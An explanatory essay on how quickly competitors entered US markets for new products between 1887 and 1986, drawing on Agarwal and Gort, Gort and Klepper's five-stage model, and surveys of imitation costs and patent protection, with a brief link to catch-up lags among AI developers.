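# How fast rivals enter after a new product appears: the US record from 1887 to 1986 and its bearing on AI developers

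## What is being timed: invention, first sale, rival entry and wide use

Around the turn of the twentieth century, a company that first sold a new kind of product in the United States had almost 33 years, on average, before competitors began to enter the market. For products first sold between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years. Both figures come from *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001), which uses the histories of 46 major product innovations.

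The figures measure the time from a product's first sale to when later competitors start to enter. They exclude the years an inventor spends before that first sale, and they don't depend on how good the competitors' versions are or how many people have bought the product.

### Four dates in the life of a product

A new product has at least four dates worth recording. Invention is when somebody has a working version, or a patent on one. Commercial introduction is the first sale. The third date is when later competitors start to enter, and the fourth is when the product comes into wide use. Wide use has no natural date, so researchers tend to pick the year in which sales take off or the year in which they peak. Agarwal and Gort measured the entry interval, which runs from commercial introduction to the start of entry by later competitors.

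The ball-point pen has gone through all four stages. John J. Loud invented one in 1888, but it failed commercially. Roughly fifty years later László Bíró, a Hungarian inventor who settled in Argentina, patented the design that eventually sold. Milton Reynolds, a Chicago businessman, put the first ball-point pen on the American market in October 1945.

The evidence on when rivals arrived is less direct. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, counted the makers of 33 products in a trade directory, the Thomas Register of American Manufacturers. She dates the pen's commercial introduction to 1948, and the curve she fitted to the number of pen makers starts at about 11. A smooth curve through four decades of counts gives only a rough estimate for its first year, so "several" is a safer reading than 11. Still, Reynolds seems to have had rivals within about three years.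 Wide use took much longer. The curve Agarwal fitted to the quantity of pens rises for about 22 years after 1948, peaking around 1970.

The time rivals took to appear depends heavily on the starting date. It was nearly sixty years from Loud's pen, at most three years from Reynolds's first sale, and almost no time from the 1948 date.

According to Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), engineers conceived of personal computers in the 1950s and could have built them in the 1960s, but the first commercial machines, the Mark-8 and the MCM-70, appeared only in 1974. The better-known Altair 8800 followed in 1975. Because two machines went on sale in the first year, the interval before a rival entered could be judged to be either zero or one year.

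### Which dates researchers compare

Studies of how long new products take to develop and spread can seem contradictory because they measure between different pairs of dates. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) measures "incubation time", the period from invention to the first substantial sales, for 32 successful consumer durables in the United States. It averaged 8.3 years and ranged from zero years for the electric knife to 23 for the dishwasher, which a Mrs Cockran invented in 1889 and which reached the market in 1912.

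Incubation time had almost no correlation with the year of launch (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none). In this sample, recent products took no less time to get from invention to market than older ones. The launches run from 1908 to 1983, which covers most of the period in which Agarwal and Gort found that the wait for rivals fell sharply. The two findings are compatible, because a company may take as long as earlier companies did to turn a patent into a product and then face imitators far sooner.

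Kohli and colleagues also measured the time from launch to peak sales, which averaged 19.6 years. Products launched later tended to peak sooner, but I hesitate to call that an acceleration.

Four of the newer products, including the personal computer and the cellular phone, had not yet peaked when the data ended in 1992. They therefore have no recorded time to peak, and the products that represent recent decades are mostly those that peaked quickly. Another study, *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, examines how fast households take up new products. It finds that purchasing power, demographics and the nature of the products account for nearly all the variation in speed, and that no systematic trend remains once those factors are in the model.

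Gort and Konakayama (1982), in *A Model of Diffusion In the Production of an Innovation*, modelled how the number of producers grows after competitors begin to enter. They left out the entry interval that comes before, saying that its length varies greatly between products and that public policy and other institutions may affect it more than they affect the later growth.

Rival entry also usually comes before wide use. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The market evolution and sales takeoff of product innovations*, argue that sales of a new product start low because its first commercial versions are primitive, and that the entry of new firms helps sales take off. If so, a pioneer may sell very little in the years before rivals enter.

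Hauser, Tellis and Griffin (2006) noted in a review of innovation research that work on market pioneering typically does not connect with work on how innovations spread. One result is that the date of commercial introduction can differ widely between sources. Kohli and colleagues put the launch of the freezer in 1929, and Agarwal puts it in 1946. For the electric shaver the years are 1931 and 1937, and for the video cassette recorder 1975 and 1974. Kohli and colleagues look for the start of substantial sales data, while Agarwal's dates are based on the trade directory. The 17-year gap for the freezer is five times the interval that Agarwal and Gort report for 1967–86, so comparisons between products are safe only when all the dates come from the same method.

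### Makers, buyers and quality

Gort and Konakayama distinguish two kinds of diffusion. Diffusion in production is the growth in the number of firms that make a product. This is also called net entry, and it equals the number of firms that start making the product in a year minus the number that stop. Diffusion in use is the spread of the product among buyers. The entry interval concerns only the makers. In principle, every household in the country could own a product while its entry interval was still running, because a single company still made every unit.

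The number of electric shaver manufacturers peaked well over a decade before sales did. In Agarwal's data, the number of manufacturers peaked when the product was five years old, which by her dating was 1942. Kohli and colleagues date the launch to 1931 and have sales peaking 25 years later, in 1956.

Entry is also a poor measure of quality. Agarwal acknowledges that a count of firms treats them all as alike and unchanging over time. A small workshop making poor pens counts as much as a large manufacturer making good ones. Similarly, she notes that the video cassette recorders of 1991 were far better than the first ones but belong to the same series because they served the same basic use.

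A rival can therefore end the entry interval years before it makes a product as good as the pioneer's, though it could also enter with a better one. The time a rival takes to match the leader's performance is a separate measure. For AI developers, this is the catch-up lag, the time between one developer's model reaching a given level of performance and a rival's model reaching it. Counting manufacturers in a directory doesn't show how long the equivalent took for historical products.

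### First-mover advantage

Economists care about the wait for rivals partly because a company might gain from it. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, by Lieberman and Montgomery, defines first-mover advantage as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. The benefit can be profit, market share or survival. Profit is probably the most meaningful of these, but most researchers measure market share because it is easiest to observe.

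The usual classification of the sources of such advantages has three headings and comes from *First Movers Advantages* (1988), an earlier article by the same two scholars.

- **Technological leadership.** The pioneer gets cheaper or better at making the product as it gains experience, or wins a race for a patent. This protects it only while the know-how stays inside the firm. Patents work much better in some industries than in others, and where technology moves quickly a rival may skip past the pioneer's version altogether.
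- **Control of scarce assets.** The pioneer takes the best raw materials or locations, and later firms must pay more or make do with worse. Lieberman and Montgomery include a place in the customer's mind among these assets.
- **Buyers' switching costs.** A customer who has trained staff on one machine and bought software for it loses that investment by changing supplier. The entrant has to offer enough to make up for the loss.

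In 1998 Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, which arise when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The pioneer has the first chance to attract many users, and newcomers then have to persuade those users to switch.

Any of these can discourage rivals and so lengthen the entry interval. They can also keep working after rivals arrive, so a short interval doesn't prove that the advantage is weak. Money market mutual funds are easy to imitate, yet Lieberman and Montgomery cite research in which the first mover held 29.2 percent of the market on average, the second 19.2 percent and the third 5.7 percent. A long interval doesn't prove a strong advantage either, since rivals may stay away simply because the market is too small to be worth entering. The limited evidence does suggest a connection, as Lieberman and Montgomery report that a longer lead over competitors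 generally increases the pioneer's advantage in market share.

Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. It is hard to judge how pioneers do overall, partly because those that failed drop out of the records. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced the history of 36 product categories and found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, compared with 8 percent of early market leaders.

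This problem also affects the timing of entry. If the true pioneer failed before the records begin, a researcher may mistake a follower for the first seller and start the interval too late. The timing also depends on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a late entrant in copiers, but Lieberman and Montgomery argue that it pioneered a separate market, plain-paper copying. Xerox's arrival starts a new interval if plain-paper copying is its own market, but otherwise Xerox is one more competitor in an old one.

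### Means and medians

The figures of 33 and 3.4 years are averages, and an average can be far from most of the individual waits. In an invented example, the makers of three products waited 10, 12 and 77 years for a competitor. The mean wait, which is the total divided by the number of products, is 33 years, though none of the three waits was close to that. The median, or middle value, is 12 years.

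Slow cases also raise the mean in real data on new products, though less dramatically. The incubation times collected by Kohli and colleagues have a mean of 8.3 years and a median of 7. Their ten major appliances took a mean of 23.6 years from launch to peak sales, but the mean falls to 20.8 without the dishwasher, which took 49. Agarwal and Gort had 46 products spread over a century, so a single long monopoly among the early ones could have raised their starting figure considerably.

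## 1978 to 1982: Gort and Klepper trace 46 products from first sale to maturity

Agarwal and Gort's work on the entry interval grew out of an older project. By 1978 Michael Gort, an economist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, and Steven Klepper had compiled histories of 46 new products, each beginning with the product's first sale. In *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations* (1982), they divided the life of a product's market into five stages according to how the number of manufacturers was changing. During Stage I, only the original producer or producers are in the market, so the length of this stage is the entry interval.

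### Counting manufacturers in a directory

Gort and Klepper counted the companies making each product in each year, mainly from the Thomas Register, which lists companies under the products they offer for sale. They also wrote to industry experts and consulted other trade sources.

The Patent Office supplied the number of patents issued each year for each product. Gort and Klepper took prices and output from government statistics, trade publications and manufacturers. They also counted improvements to each product and to the way firms made it, partly from histories that individual companies provided.

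Few of the 46 histories were complete. Gort and Konakayama, who drew on the same collection, found only six products with figures for output, prices, patents and number of firms over the whole period they needed. The firm counts were the most complete, which is one reason Gort and Klepper based their scheme mainly on the number of producers.

A directory records offers of sale, so a company that stops making a product for a year but sells from its warehouse stays in the listing. Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, give this as one reason they found somewhat lower exit rates than studies that used census data on production. A firm that stops making the product counts as an exit even if it stays in business making other things.

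Yearly totals show only net entry. If a market has 40 producers in two successive years, it may be that no firms entered or left, or that ten new firms replaced ten others. For their 1996 study, Agarwal and Gort went back to the Register and traced individual companies in 25 product markets up to 1991. They found 2,985 entrants.

### The five stages

Gort and Klepper measured a product's age from its first sale. The later boundaries all depend on net entry:

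- **Stage I** runs from the first sale to the point at which net entry takes off.
- **Stage II** is the period of rapid net entry, and it ends when net entry slows drastically.
- **Stage III** is a plateau, with net entry low or at zero. Many products skip it.
- **Stage IV** is the shakeout. It starts when net entry turns negative and stays negative for an appreciable time.
- **Stage V** is the mature market, in which the number of producers has settled. It lasts until something fundamental disturbs the market again.

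Setting the boundaries takes some judgement, because terms like "appreciable" and "drastically" are loose enough to move a boundary by a year or two either way. But the boundaries don't depend on sales, prices or patents, so a researcher can study how prices behave in Stage II, for example, without having used prices to decide when Stage II began.

The number of producers in an industry can swing widely. American car makers peaked at 272 and had fallen to 9 by the end of the period Klepper charted in a later set of workshop slides. The number of tyre makers fell from 278 to 43. By 1930, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had more than 80 percent of the car market.

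Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study gives the length of each stage for its 25 products. They split Stages II and IV into two parts each, by whether the change in the number of firms was speeding up or slowing down.

| Stage | Number of producers | Mean length (years) | Median length (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One or a few | 9.8 | 7 |
| II, first part | Rises at a growing pace | 13.7 | 10 |
| II, second part | Rises at a slowing pace | 5.8 | 3.5 |
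| III | Roughly level | 6.4 | 5 |
| IV, first part | Falls at a growing pace | 10.1 | 9 |
| IV, second part | Falls at a slowing pace | 7.1 | 7 |
| V, up to 1991 | No steady trend | 15.0 | 10 |

Tracing individual firms also shows that the shakeout comes from both falling entry and rising exit. In an average year of Stage II, new entrants equal 21 percent of existing firms, and 5 percent of firms leave. By Stage IV, the shakeout, entry has dropped to 5 percent and exit has climbed to 11 percent, so more than twice as many firms leave as enter.

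### How long Stage I lasted

Stage I lasted 9.8 years on average in these 25 markets, with a median of 7. These figures pool products from different decades, so they don't show the decline over time that Agarwal and Gort reported in 2001.

Gort and Klepper observed that rapid entry rarely begins as soon as a product goes on sale, according to *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2006), which reanalysed the data. Cars, for example, sold in very small numbers at first, and the market took years to develop.

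The original producers weren't necessarily alone throughout Stage I, either. The 1996 study defines the stage more loosely than Gort and Konakayama do, as a period with "at most only several sellers", which fits its counts. Of the 2,985 entrants, 331 arrived during Stage I, or about 13 per product. That total includes the original producers, and some firms will have left before the stage ended. Even so, a typical market in the sample must have had some competition before net entry took off. The average of 9.8 years is therefore better understood as the time until many competitors entered than as the time until the first one did.

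### Knowledge outside the industry and experience inside it

Gort and Klepper explain the stages by who holds useful knowledge about the product. When a product is new, much of the knowledge that could improve it is held by people who don't yet make it, such as engineers in neighbouring industries and independent inventors. They can profit from what they know by entering the market. As the market ages, existing producers learn from making and selling the product, and most of what they learn stays inside their firms. Once this inside knowledge outweighs what outsiders can offer, fewer new firms find entry worthwhile. The less efficient producers then start to leave, and the number of producers falls.

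The record of innovations gives this account some support. Gort and Klepper found that technical change tends to be fastest in Stages II and IV. In Stage II, a far larger share of innovations came from inventors outside the existing firms, and more of them were likely to be fundamental innovations, which other companies can adopt fairly easily. Stage IV innovations were mostly refinements. These often depend on knowledge that a firm keeps to itself, so the firm that develops them tends to keep the benefit.

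Entry is high in Stage II and low in Stage IV, even though technical change is rapid in both, so rapid change evidently doesn't bring in new competitors by itself. It seems to encourage entry when outsiders can get the new knowledge and discourage it when they can't.

If entrants bring superior knowledge with them, they should do well where knowledge matters most. Agarwal and Gort's 1996 data can also be used to check this. They divided their products into 16 technical ones, from industries with a high share of research staff, and 9 non-technical ones, and calculated what fraction of firms survived another four years. For technical products, 80 percent of recent entrants survived, compared with 75 percent of established firms. For non-technical products, 71 percent of recent entrants survived, compared with 76 percent of established firms. This fits the theory, but the differences are small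 and the one for non-technical products is not statistically significant.

Among firms that entered in the first two stages, the risk of failure kept falling even after they were 40 years old. Experience alone doesn't easily explain this, because earlier work by Gort and a co-author had found that learning within an organisation is largely complete after 12 years, and any protection from experience should stop growing at about that age. Agarwal and Gort conclude that survival depends more on what a firm had when it entered, such as managerial talent or a successful record in a related industry, than on what it learned afterwards. This doesn't overturn the earlier theory, which is about why new firms stop entering, but it suggests that "accumulated experience" covers several advantages that are hard to tell apart.

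Economists have also proposed different causes for the shakeout. One is that a new production method, such as the assembly line, makes large factories so much cheaper to run that the market has room for only a few. Another is that many entrants discover after some years that they aren't good at the business. Either could be true without changing the account of Stages I and II, because both explanations begin after competitors have entered the market.

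### Gort and Konakayama's entry equation

Gort and Konakayama expressed part of this reasoning mathematically in a working paper of November 1978, which they published in 1982. They started from a "demonstration effect". A company considering a new market can't know how risky it is, but can see how many others have entered and stayed. The more producers there are, the safer the market looks and the more likely each outsider is to enter.

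In its simplest form the model is a single equation:

dn/dt = a n (1 − n/N) − d n

Here n is the number of firms making the product, and dn/dt is net entry, the rate at which that number changes. N is the number of firms that could plausibly make the product, including those that already do. The entry rate, a, sets how strongly existing producers attract new ones. The exit rate, d, is the fraction of producers that stop making the product in a year.

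The first term is the number of firms entering. It is small when n is small, because there are few producers to set an example, and when n is close to N, because hardly any firms are left to enter. The second term is the number of firms leaving, a fixed share of those in the market.

Suppose that 100 firms could make some product, that two already do, and that a is 0.5 and d is 0.1. Each of the 98 outsiders then has a 1 percent chance (a × n/N) of entering during a year, so about one new firm enters. Once 40 firms make the product, the chance is 20 percent, and the 60 remaining outsiders yield 12 new firms a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how entry speeds up as the number of firms grows from 2 to 40.

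| Year | Producers | Firms entering per year | Firms leaving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 13 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 47 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| 15 | 73 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 79 | 8.3 | 7.9 |

The number of producers follows an S-curve. It grows slowly at first, climbs steeply around the tenth year and then levels off when as many firms leave as enter. Setting entry equal to exit gives a(1 − n/N) = d, so n = N(1 − d/a). In the example, this is 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.5), or 80 firms, with eight entering and eight leaving every year. If the exit rate doubled to 0.2, the number would level off at 60. If d were equal to or larger than a, the number of producers would shrink to zero.

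The slow start comes entirely from the demonstration effect. If each outsider had a constant 5 percent chance of entering every year, about five firms would enter in the first year, and net entry would decline from then on. Zvi Griliches had used the same kind of S-curve model in 1957 to describe how American farmers took up hybrid corn. Gort and Konakayama credit his work and apply the model to producers instead of users.

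If a and d are fixed, the curve never turns down, so this simple equation cannot produce a shakeout. Gort and Konakayama tested a version against data in which both rates vary. Entry becomes less likely as existing firms build up experience and goodwill, which they measured by total output to date. Exit becomes more likely when prices or sales have fallen short of firms' expectations. Even with this version, Gort and Konakayama followed each product only until its number of producers peaked.

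### The test on six products

The six products with complete enough records were DDT, streptomycin, styrene, television receivers, transistors and cathode ray tubes. Each series covered 8 to 12 years between 1944 and 1965. Gort and Konakayama measured N as the number of firms in the product's wider industry, reasoning that companies in that industry have the technical means to make the product.

The equation accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in net entry, and the results strongly supported both main ideas. A 1 percent increase in the demonstration effect went with a 1.87 percent increase in entry, and a 1 percent increase in accumulated experience went with a 2.88 percent decrease.

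Fast growth in output per firm, which might have signalled unmet demand and high profits, had no significant effect. Neither did the number of patents or the number of improvements to products and processes. Gort and Konakayama attribute the patent and improvement results more to poor measures than to innovation being unimportant. A patent count gives trivial patents the same weight as important ones, and in many years no improvements were recorded.

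The test has a weakness in how it measures experience. It uses output so far as a share of output by the end of the series, which can only rise and is highest just as the number of firms peaks. Net entry falls towards zero at a peak by definition, so the two would show some negative relation even if experience kept nobody out. Gort and Konakayama saw a version of this problem and added the number of years remaining until the peak as a separate variable. It explained nothing further, which is reassuring, though six short series are too little evidence to rule the problem out. The estimates also changed materially when they used ordinary regression, which doesn't force the probabilities of entry and exit to stay between zero and one.

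### Why the model begins after Stage I

The equation explains little about how long the first firm goes without a rival. In the invented example, a market with one firm would grow at about 40 percent a year and gain its second firm in under two years. The equation implies that any product that later attracts producers quickly must also attract its first rivals quickly. It can produce a long monopoly followed by a rush of entrants, which is what Stage I and Stage II look like for many products, only if something outside the equation holds the entry rate down at first and then stops.

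Gort and Konakayama note that they had "said nothing about the role of a small number of critical patents", although many people believed that patents had mattered in some of these markets. They began each series when entry took off, or when complete data started if that was later.

Gort and Konakayama concluded that entry after take-off depends on the example of other firms, the experience of existing firms and the supply of potential entrants. They doubted that public policy could do much about any of these. They suggested that policy and other institutions may matter more for the length of Stage I, but did not test this. If they were right, the entry interval depends partly on the laws and institutions of the time.

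### From 2 years to 63

The differences between products are easiest to see in their age when the shakeout began, which Gort and Klepper reported for 39 products. Jovanovic and Tse list the eight that also have data on how fast the price fell before the shakeout, and two products that hadn't had a shakeout when the data ended.

| Product | Age when shakeout began (years) | Average yearly fall in price |
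|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent lamps | 2 | 21% |
| Penicillin | 7 | 57% |
| Electric shavers | 8 | 5% |
| DDT | 12 | 20% |
| Styrene | 31 | 6% |
| Television | 33 | 5% |
| Phonograph records | 36 | 3% |
| Zippers | 63 | 4% |
| Ball-point pens | more than 28 | 7% |
| Nylon | more than 34 | 3% |

These ages put an upper limit on Stage I, since a shakeout can't begin until competitors have arrived. The first makers of fluorescent lamps must have had rivals in less than two years, and the first makers of penicillin in less than seven. The limit for zippers is too high to be very useful. Kohli and colleagues recount that inventors patented zippers in 1893 and the modern form in 1913, but sales didn't take off until the 1930s, so there may have been little demand for much of the 63 years.

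Jovanovic and Tse noticed that shakeouts tend to come sooner where prices fall faster, and they built a model to explain why. In the model, firms buy a large amount of equipment at about the same time when a market opens. Better equipment then becomes available and pushes the product's price down, until the old machines no longer earn enough to cover the cost of maintaining them. Because the original machines are about the same age, they all reach this point together. An owner who was thinking of leaving the business then has good reason to leave instead of buying new machines. The shakeout comes sooner when technology improves faster.

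They also considered whether falling demand could explain the pattern, since it would both lower prices and drive firms out. But shakeouts came earlier and prices fell faster in products whose output rose during the shakeout, the opposite of what falling demand would produce. On average, the shakeout in these products began after 13.3 years and prices had been dropping by 28 percent a year, compared with 30.4 years and 7 percent for products whose output fell.

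The model accounts for about half the variation in the eight ages, but it is less helpful among products whose prices fell slowly. Prices of electric shavers and zippers fell at almost the same rate, yet their shakeouts began 55 years apart.

Part of the problem is that time is measured from the first sale. In some industries only a few firms enter during Stage I, so there is no initial burst of investment to wear out later. For a second test, Jovanovic and Tse measured time from the take-off in entry to the midpoint of the shakeout. They also replaced Gort and Klepper's television data with a series that dates the first commercial sales to 1947 instead of 1929. That change alone would make television 18 years younger at any later event. The broad relation still held after these changes, though the fit was slightly looser.

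### Agarwal extends the record to 1991

Gort and Klepper's data stopped in 1973, when many of the products had not yet matured. Agarwal extended the record by 18 years, collecting the data from scratch instead of adding to the old figures. She could cover 31 of the original products, and she added contact lenses and video cassette recorders.

The products she left out show how hard it is to keep a consistent count over decades. She excluded nylon, computers and solar batteries because the Register had gaps or their definitions had changed too much. DDT and cryogenic tanks had gone off the market, and penicillin and streptomycin had become part of a single category, antibiotics. She dropped a few others for lack of time.

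Agarwal also changed the method by fitting a smooth curve to each product's annual figures, with the product's age as the only explanatory variable. The expected shape for the number of firms was a rise followed by a fall, and 25 of the 33 products showed it. The electric shaver was an exception because its number of makers peaked so early that the curve missed the rise. Ball-point pens were another because the number of makers was still growing when the data ended.

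In the 17 markets for which she could find figures, prices and output followed the expected course even more closely. Prices fell by almost 10 percent in the average product's first year and by less than 1 percent a year after three decades. Annual output growth slowed from 28 percent at first to less than 5 percent later on. First-year sales growth also varied widely, from 7 percent for freezers to 90 percent for video cassette recorders.

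Agarwal departs from Gort and Klepper only on patents. They had found that patenting rises from stage to stage, but she used annual data over a longer period and found that it eventually declines for most products. For 11 of the 20 technical products, patenting peaked while the number of firms was already falling. She suggests that competition may be fiercer at that point, or that firms may have used up the major ideas and be patenting many small improvements.

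Seventeen of the products had not reached their final stage by 1973, so data from later years could test the five-stage pattern. Agarwal reports that these products went on to behave much as Gort and Klepper's account predicted. But additional data could considerably change the timing of the stages. Gort and Konakayama's series for styrene ended in 1965, when the number of producers was the highest it had been. In Agarwal's longer series, the number peaked when the product was 44 years old, in about 1982.

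She fitted curves to the whole life of each product instead of using the stages, so her results confirm the rise and fall in the number of producers but include no new estimate of how long the first producers had the market to themselves.

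## 1981 to 2000: surveys ask firms how quickly and cheaply they can be copied

A trade directory shows when a rival began to offer a product, but not when the rival found out how the product worked or how long it then took to build one. To learn that, economists had to ask the companies. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study to do so, *Imitation Costs and Patents*, in 1981.

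### What copying costs

The three economists collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield defines imitation cost as everything the copier spends to get its own version on sale, including research, a prototype, a factory and the start of marketing. If the original has a patent, the cost of inventing around the patent counts too. Imitation time runs from the start of the copier's research to its first sale.

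On average, copying a product cost about 65 percent as much as creating it and took about 70 percent as long, but the cost ratio was below 40 percent or above 90 percent for about half of the products. For roughly one in seven, the copier had to spend at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had experience with related products. No patent disclosed that experience, and rivals couldn't easily acquire it.

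For 34 of the products, the figures come from actual imitations. The other 14 had no imitator yet, so the innovating firms estimated how much time and money copying would take. Those estimates are less trustworthy because a firm may well overrate how hard its own product is to copy.

Firms reported that patents usually had a modest effect on imitation. They estimated that a patent had raised the cost of imitating their patented products by a median of 11 percent, with increases of about 30 percent for prescription drugs, 10 percent for chemicals and 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Firms believed that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent.

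Products that were cheap to copy relative to their original cost were more likely to attract an imitator. Within four years of launch, 60 percent of the successful patented products had one. This is roughly consistent with Agarwal and Gort's figure of 3.4 years for rivals to enter after a product was first sold in 1967–86. However, Agarwal and Gort studied products that opened new markets, while Mansfield and his co-authors took recent products more or less at random from established firms.

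### How soon rivals know

Imitation time starts when the copier begins work, which may be before the original goes on sale or long after. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to study an earlier stage, when rivals learn about a new technology. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

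Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) note in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* that in nine of the ten industries Mansfield surveyed, the typical answer for a new product was six to twelve months. Their own larger survey, run in 1983, collected answers from 650 research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing. Each manager described what was typical of their industry, which made it easier to answer without revealing company secrets.

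The managers rated seven ways of learning about a competitor's new product, from 1 for "not at all effective" to 7 for "very effective". A firm's own research came first, with an average of 5.0. A laboratory that knows a competitor has succeeded can run experiments to find out how. Taking the product apart came next at 4.8, followed by buying a licence at 4.6. Taking the product apart scored only 4.1 as a way of learning about manufacturing processes, because a customer can dismantle a machine but can't see the factory that made it.

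Hiring the innovator's research staff, reading publications or attending technical meetings, and reading patents each averaged between 4.0 and 4.1. Conversations with the innovator's employees averaged 3.6. Hiring and conversations scored much higher in a group of 43 industries, where hiring was the best way to learn about a new process, at 5.1, and conversations scored 4.8.

Such conversations are not necessarily indiscreet. *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (von Hippel, 1986) reports that process engineers at competing firms trade proprietary know-how through very active informal networks.

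The seven ways of learning don't include suppliers or customers, although Levin and colleagues asked elsewhere in the survey how much both contribute to an industry's technical progress. Fadeev, of Duke University's business school, argues that firms have considerable control over what they know and deliberately share it with a limited set of business partners. If he is right, a firm's suppliers may learn what it knows quickly while rivals that aren't partners learn little. That is hard to reconcile with leaks to rivals within a year, unless most of what leaks is how a product works in general and firms share the detailed know-how only with partners.

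### How long duplication takes

Levin and colleagues also asked how long a competitor would take to duplicate an innovation well enough "to have a significant impact on the market". The table shows how many of 129 industries had each typical answer for new products.

| Time to duplicate | Major, unpatented | Major, patented | Ordinary, unpatented | Ordinary, patented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 3 | 2 | 18 | 5 |
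| 6 months to 1 year | 22 | 6 | 67 | 39 |
| 1 to 3 years | 89 | 64 | 39 | 72 |
| 3 to 5 years | 12 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Over 5 years | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Timely duplication not possible | 2 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

For major products, one to three years was the most common estimate of the time needed to copy them, with or without a patent. But firms in 57 industries said a patented major product would take more than three years to copy or could not be copied, compared with 15 industries for an unpatented one. The cost estimates agree fairly well with those in the 1981 study. The most common estimate for copying a major unpatented product was 51 to 75 percent of the innovator's research and development cost.

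Patents can also help imitators, because a patent has to describe the invention. In every category of innovation, managers in at least two industries reported that patents reduced the cost or time of duplication. Complexity sometimes protects a product better than a patent does. Guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were expensive to copy even though their patents were fairly ineffective.

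Managers most often said that only three to five firms could copy a major innovation, and that six to ten could copy an ordinary one. Yet the markets in Agarwal and Gort's 1996 study averaged about 119 entrants. The two findings may be compatible, because the managers were judging who could copy a given innovation, while the entrants arrived over several decades and included firms that didn't exist when the product was new.

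The managers were also poorly placed to see some potential rivals. Levin and colleagues surveyed only companies with publicly traded securities, so they missed many start-ups. Richard Gilbert, an economist who commented on the paper, noted that the survey also missed competitors that had already failed. Managers in the same industry often disagreed, and once their individual answers are taken into account, the time required for duplication differs clearly between industries but the cost doesn't.

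### From knowing to selling

A rival has to learn how a product works, become able to make it and then sell it. Mansfield's 1985 figures cover the first step. The imitation times in the 1981 study run from the start of research to the first sale, and the 1983 survey measures the time to a noticeable effect on the market. The entry interval depends on when competitors start selling, so it can last for years after they learn how the product works.

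Suppose a company spends five years and $20 million developing a new industrial coating. Within a year of its launch, a rival knows what the coating contains and how it works. At the average ratios from the 1981 study, the rival can bring out its own version in 3.5 years (0.70 × 5) for $13 million (0.65 × 20). If it starts as soon as it understands the coating, it makes its first sale within 4.5 years of the original launch.

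The rival may have good reason to wait, though. Suppose it expects to win a quarter of the market and keep 20 percent of its sales as profit, and wants its $13 million back within five years. It then needs $2.6 million a year in profit, which requires a market of $52 million (52 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2.6). The pioneer sells $13 million of the coating in the first year, $26 million in the second and $52 million in the third, so a cautious rival starts work at the end of the third year.

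| Years after the pioneer's first sale | Position of the rival |
|---|---|
| 1 | Knows how the coating works |
| 3 | Starts development, now that the market is large enough |
| 4.5 | Has a working sample |
| 6 | Has a factory and can make the coating in quantity |
| 6.5 | Makes its first sale |

If the rival had learned the secret in one month instead of twelve, it would still have waited until the end of the third year and entered at 6.5 years. Faster leaks lead to earlier entry only when lack of knowledge is delaying the rival.

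The wait could also be much shorter. Suppose the pioneer decided to develop the coating four years before launch and the decision leaked after 18 months. A rival that began at once would start 2.5 years before the launch, so if it needed 3.5 years, it would enter one year after the pioneer. This assumes that the rival could work just as fast without a finished product to take apart, which is doubtful.

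These numbers are invented, but a real oil company had the know-how for a new process about three years before it could start building. Around 1909 William Burton, head of production at Standard Oil of Indiana, invented thermal cracking, which gets much more gasoline from a barrel of crude oil. Scherer (2005), in *Technological Innovation and Monopolization*, recounts that Standard's headquarters in New York considered the process too dangerous and refused the $1 million needed to develop and install it. The project went ahead only after the Indiana company became independent in 1912.

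### Patents, secrecy or a head start

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of managers at 1,478 research laboratories belonging to American manufacturers. The managers gave the share of their laboratory's recent innovations for which each kind of protection had been effective, rather than a score from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages for new products in both surveys.

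| Protection | 1983 survey: score from 1 to 7 | 1994 survey: share of product innovations |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 53% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 51% |
| Manufacturing capability | Not asked | 46% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 43% |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.1 | Not asked |
| Patents | 4.3 | 35% |

Respondents in both surveys rated lead time, the advantage of being on the market before anyone else, highly. Lead time can help a firm profit even when its product is easy to copy. Levin and colleagues found almost no relation between how long duplication took in an industry and how effective its managers considered lead time. A firm may earn much of its return before the copy arrives, or use the time before then to cut its costs and win customers.

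Zvi Griliches, the other economist who commented on the 1987 paper, doubted that much could be learned about industries from these scores. One manager may give a 5 where another would give a 4 or a 6. He also argued that lead time, secrecy and good service are ways of succeeding, and that a firm can't simply decide to have them. When he reanalysed the data, managers' ratings of patents differed clearly between industries, but their ratings of most other kinds of protection differed much less.

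The patent result does seem solid. In the 1983 survey, drugs was the only one of the 18 most heavily sampled industries where most managers rated product patents above every other kind of protection. Levin and colleagues suggest that patents work well for chemicals because it is easy to check whether two molecules are identical. It is much harder to show that parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way. Managers said the most serious weakness of patents was that rivals could legally "invent around" them.

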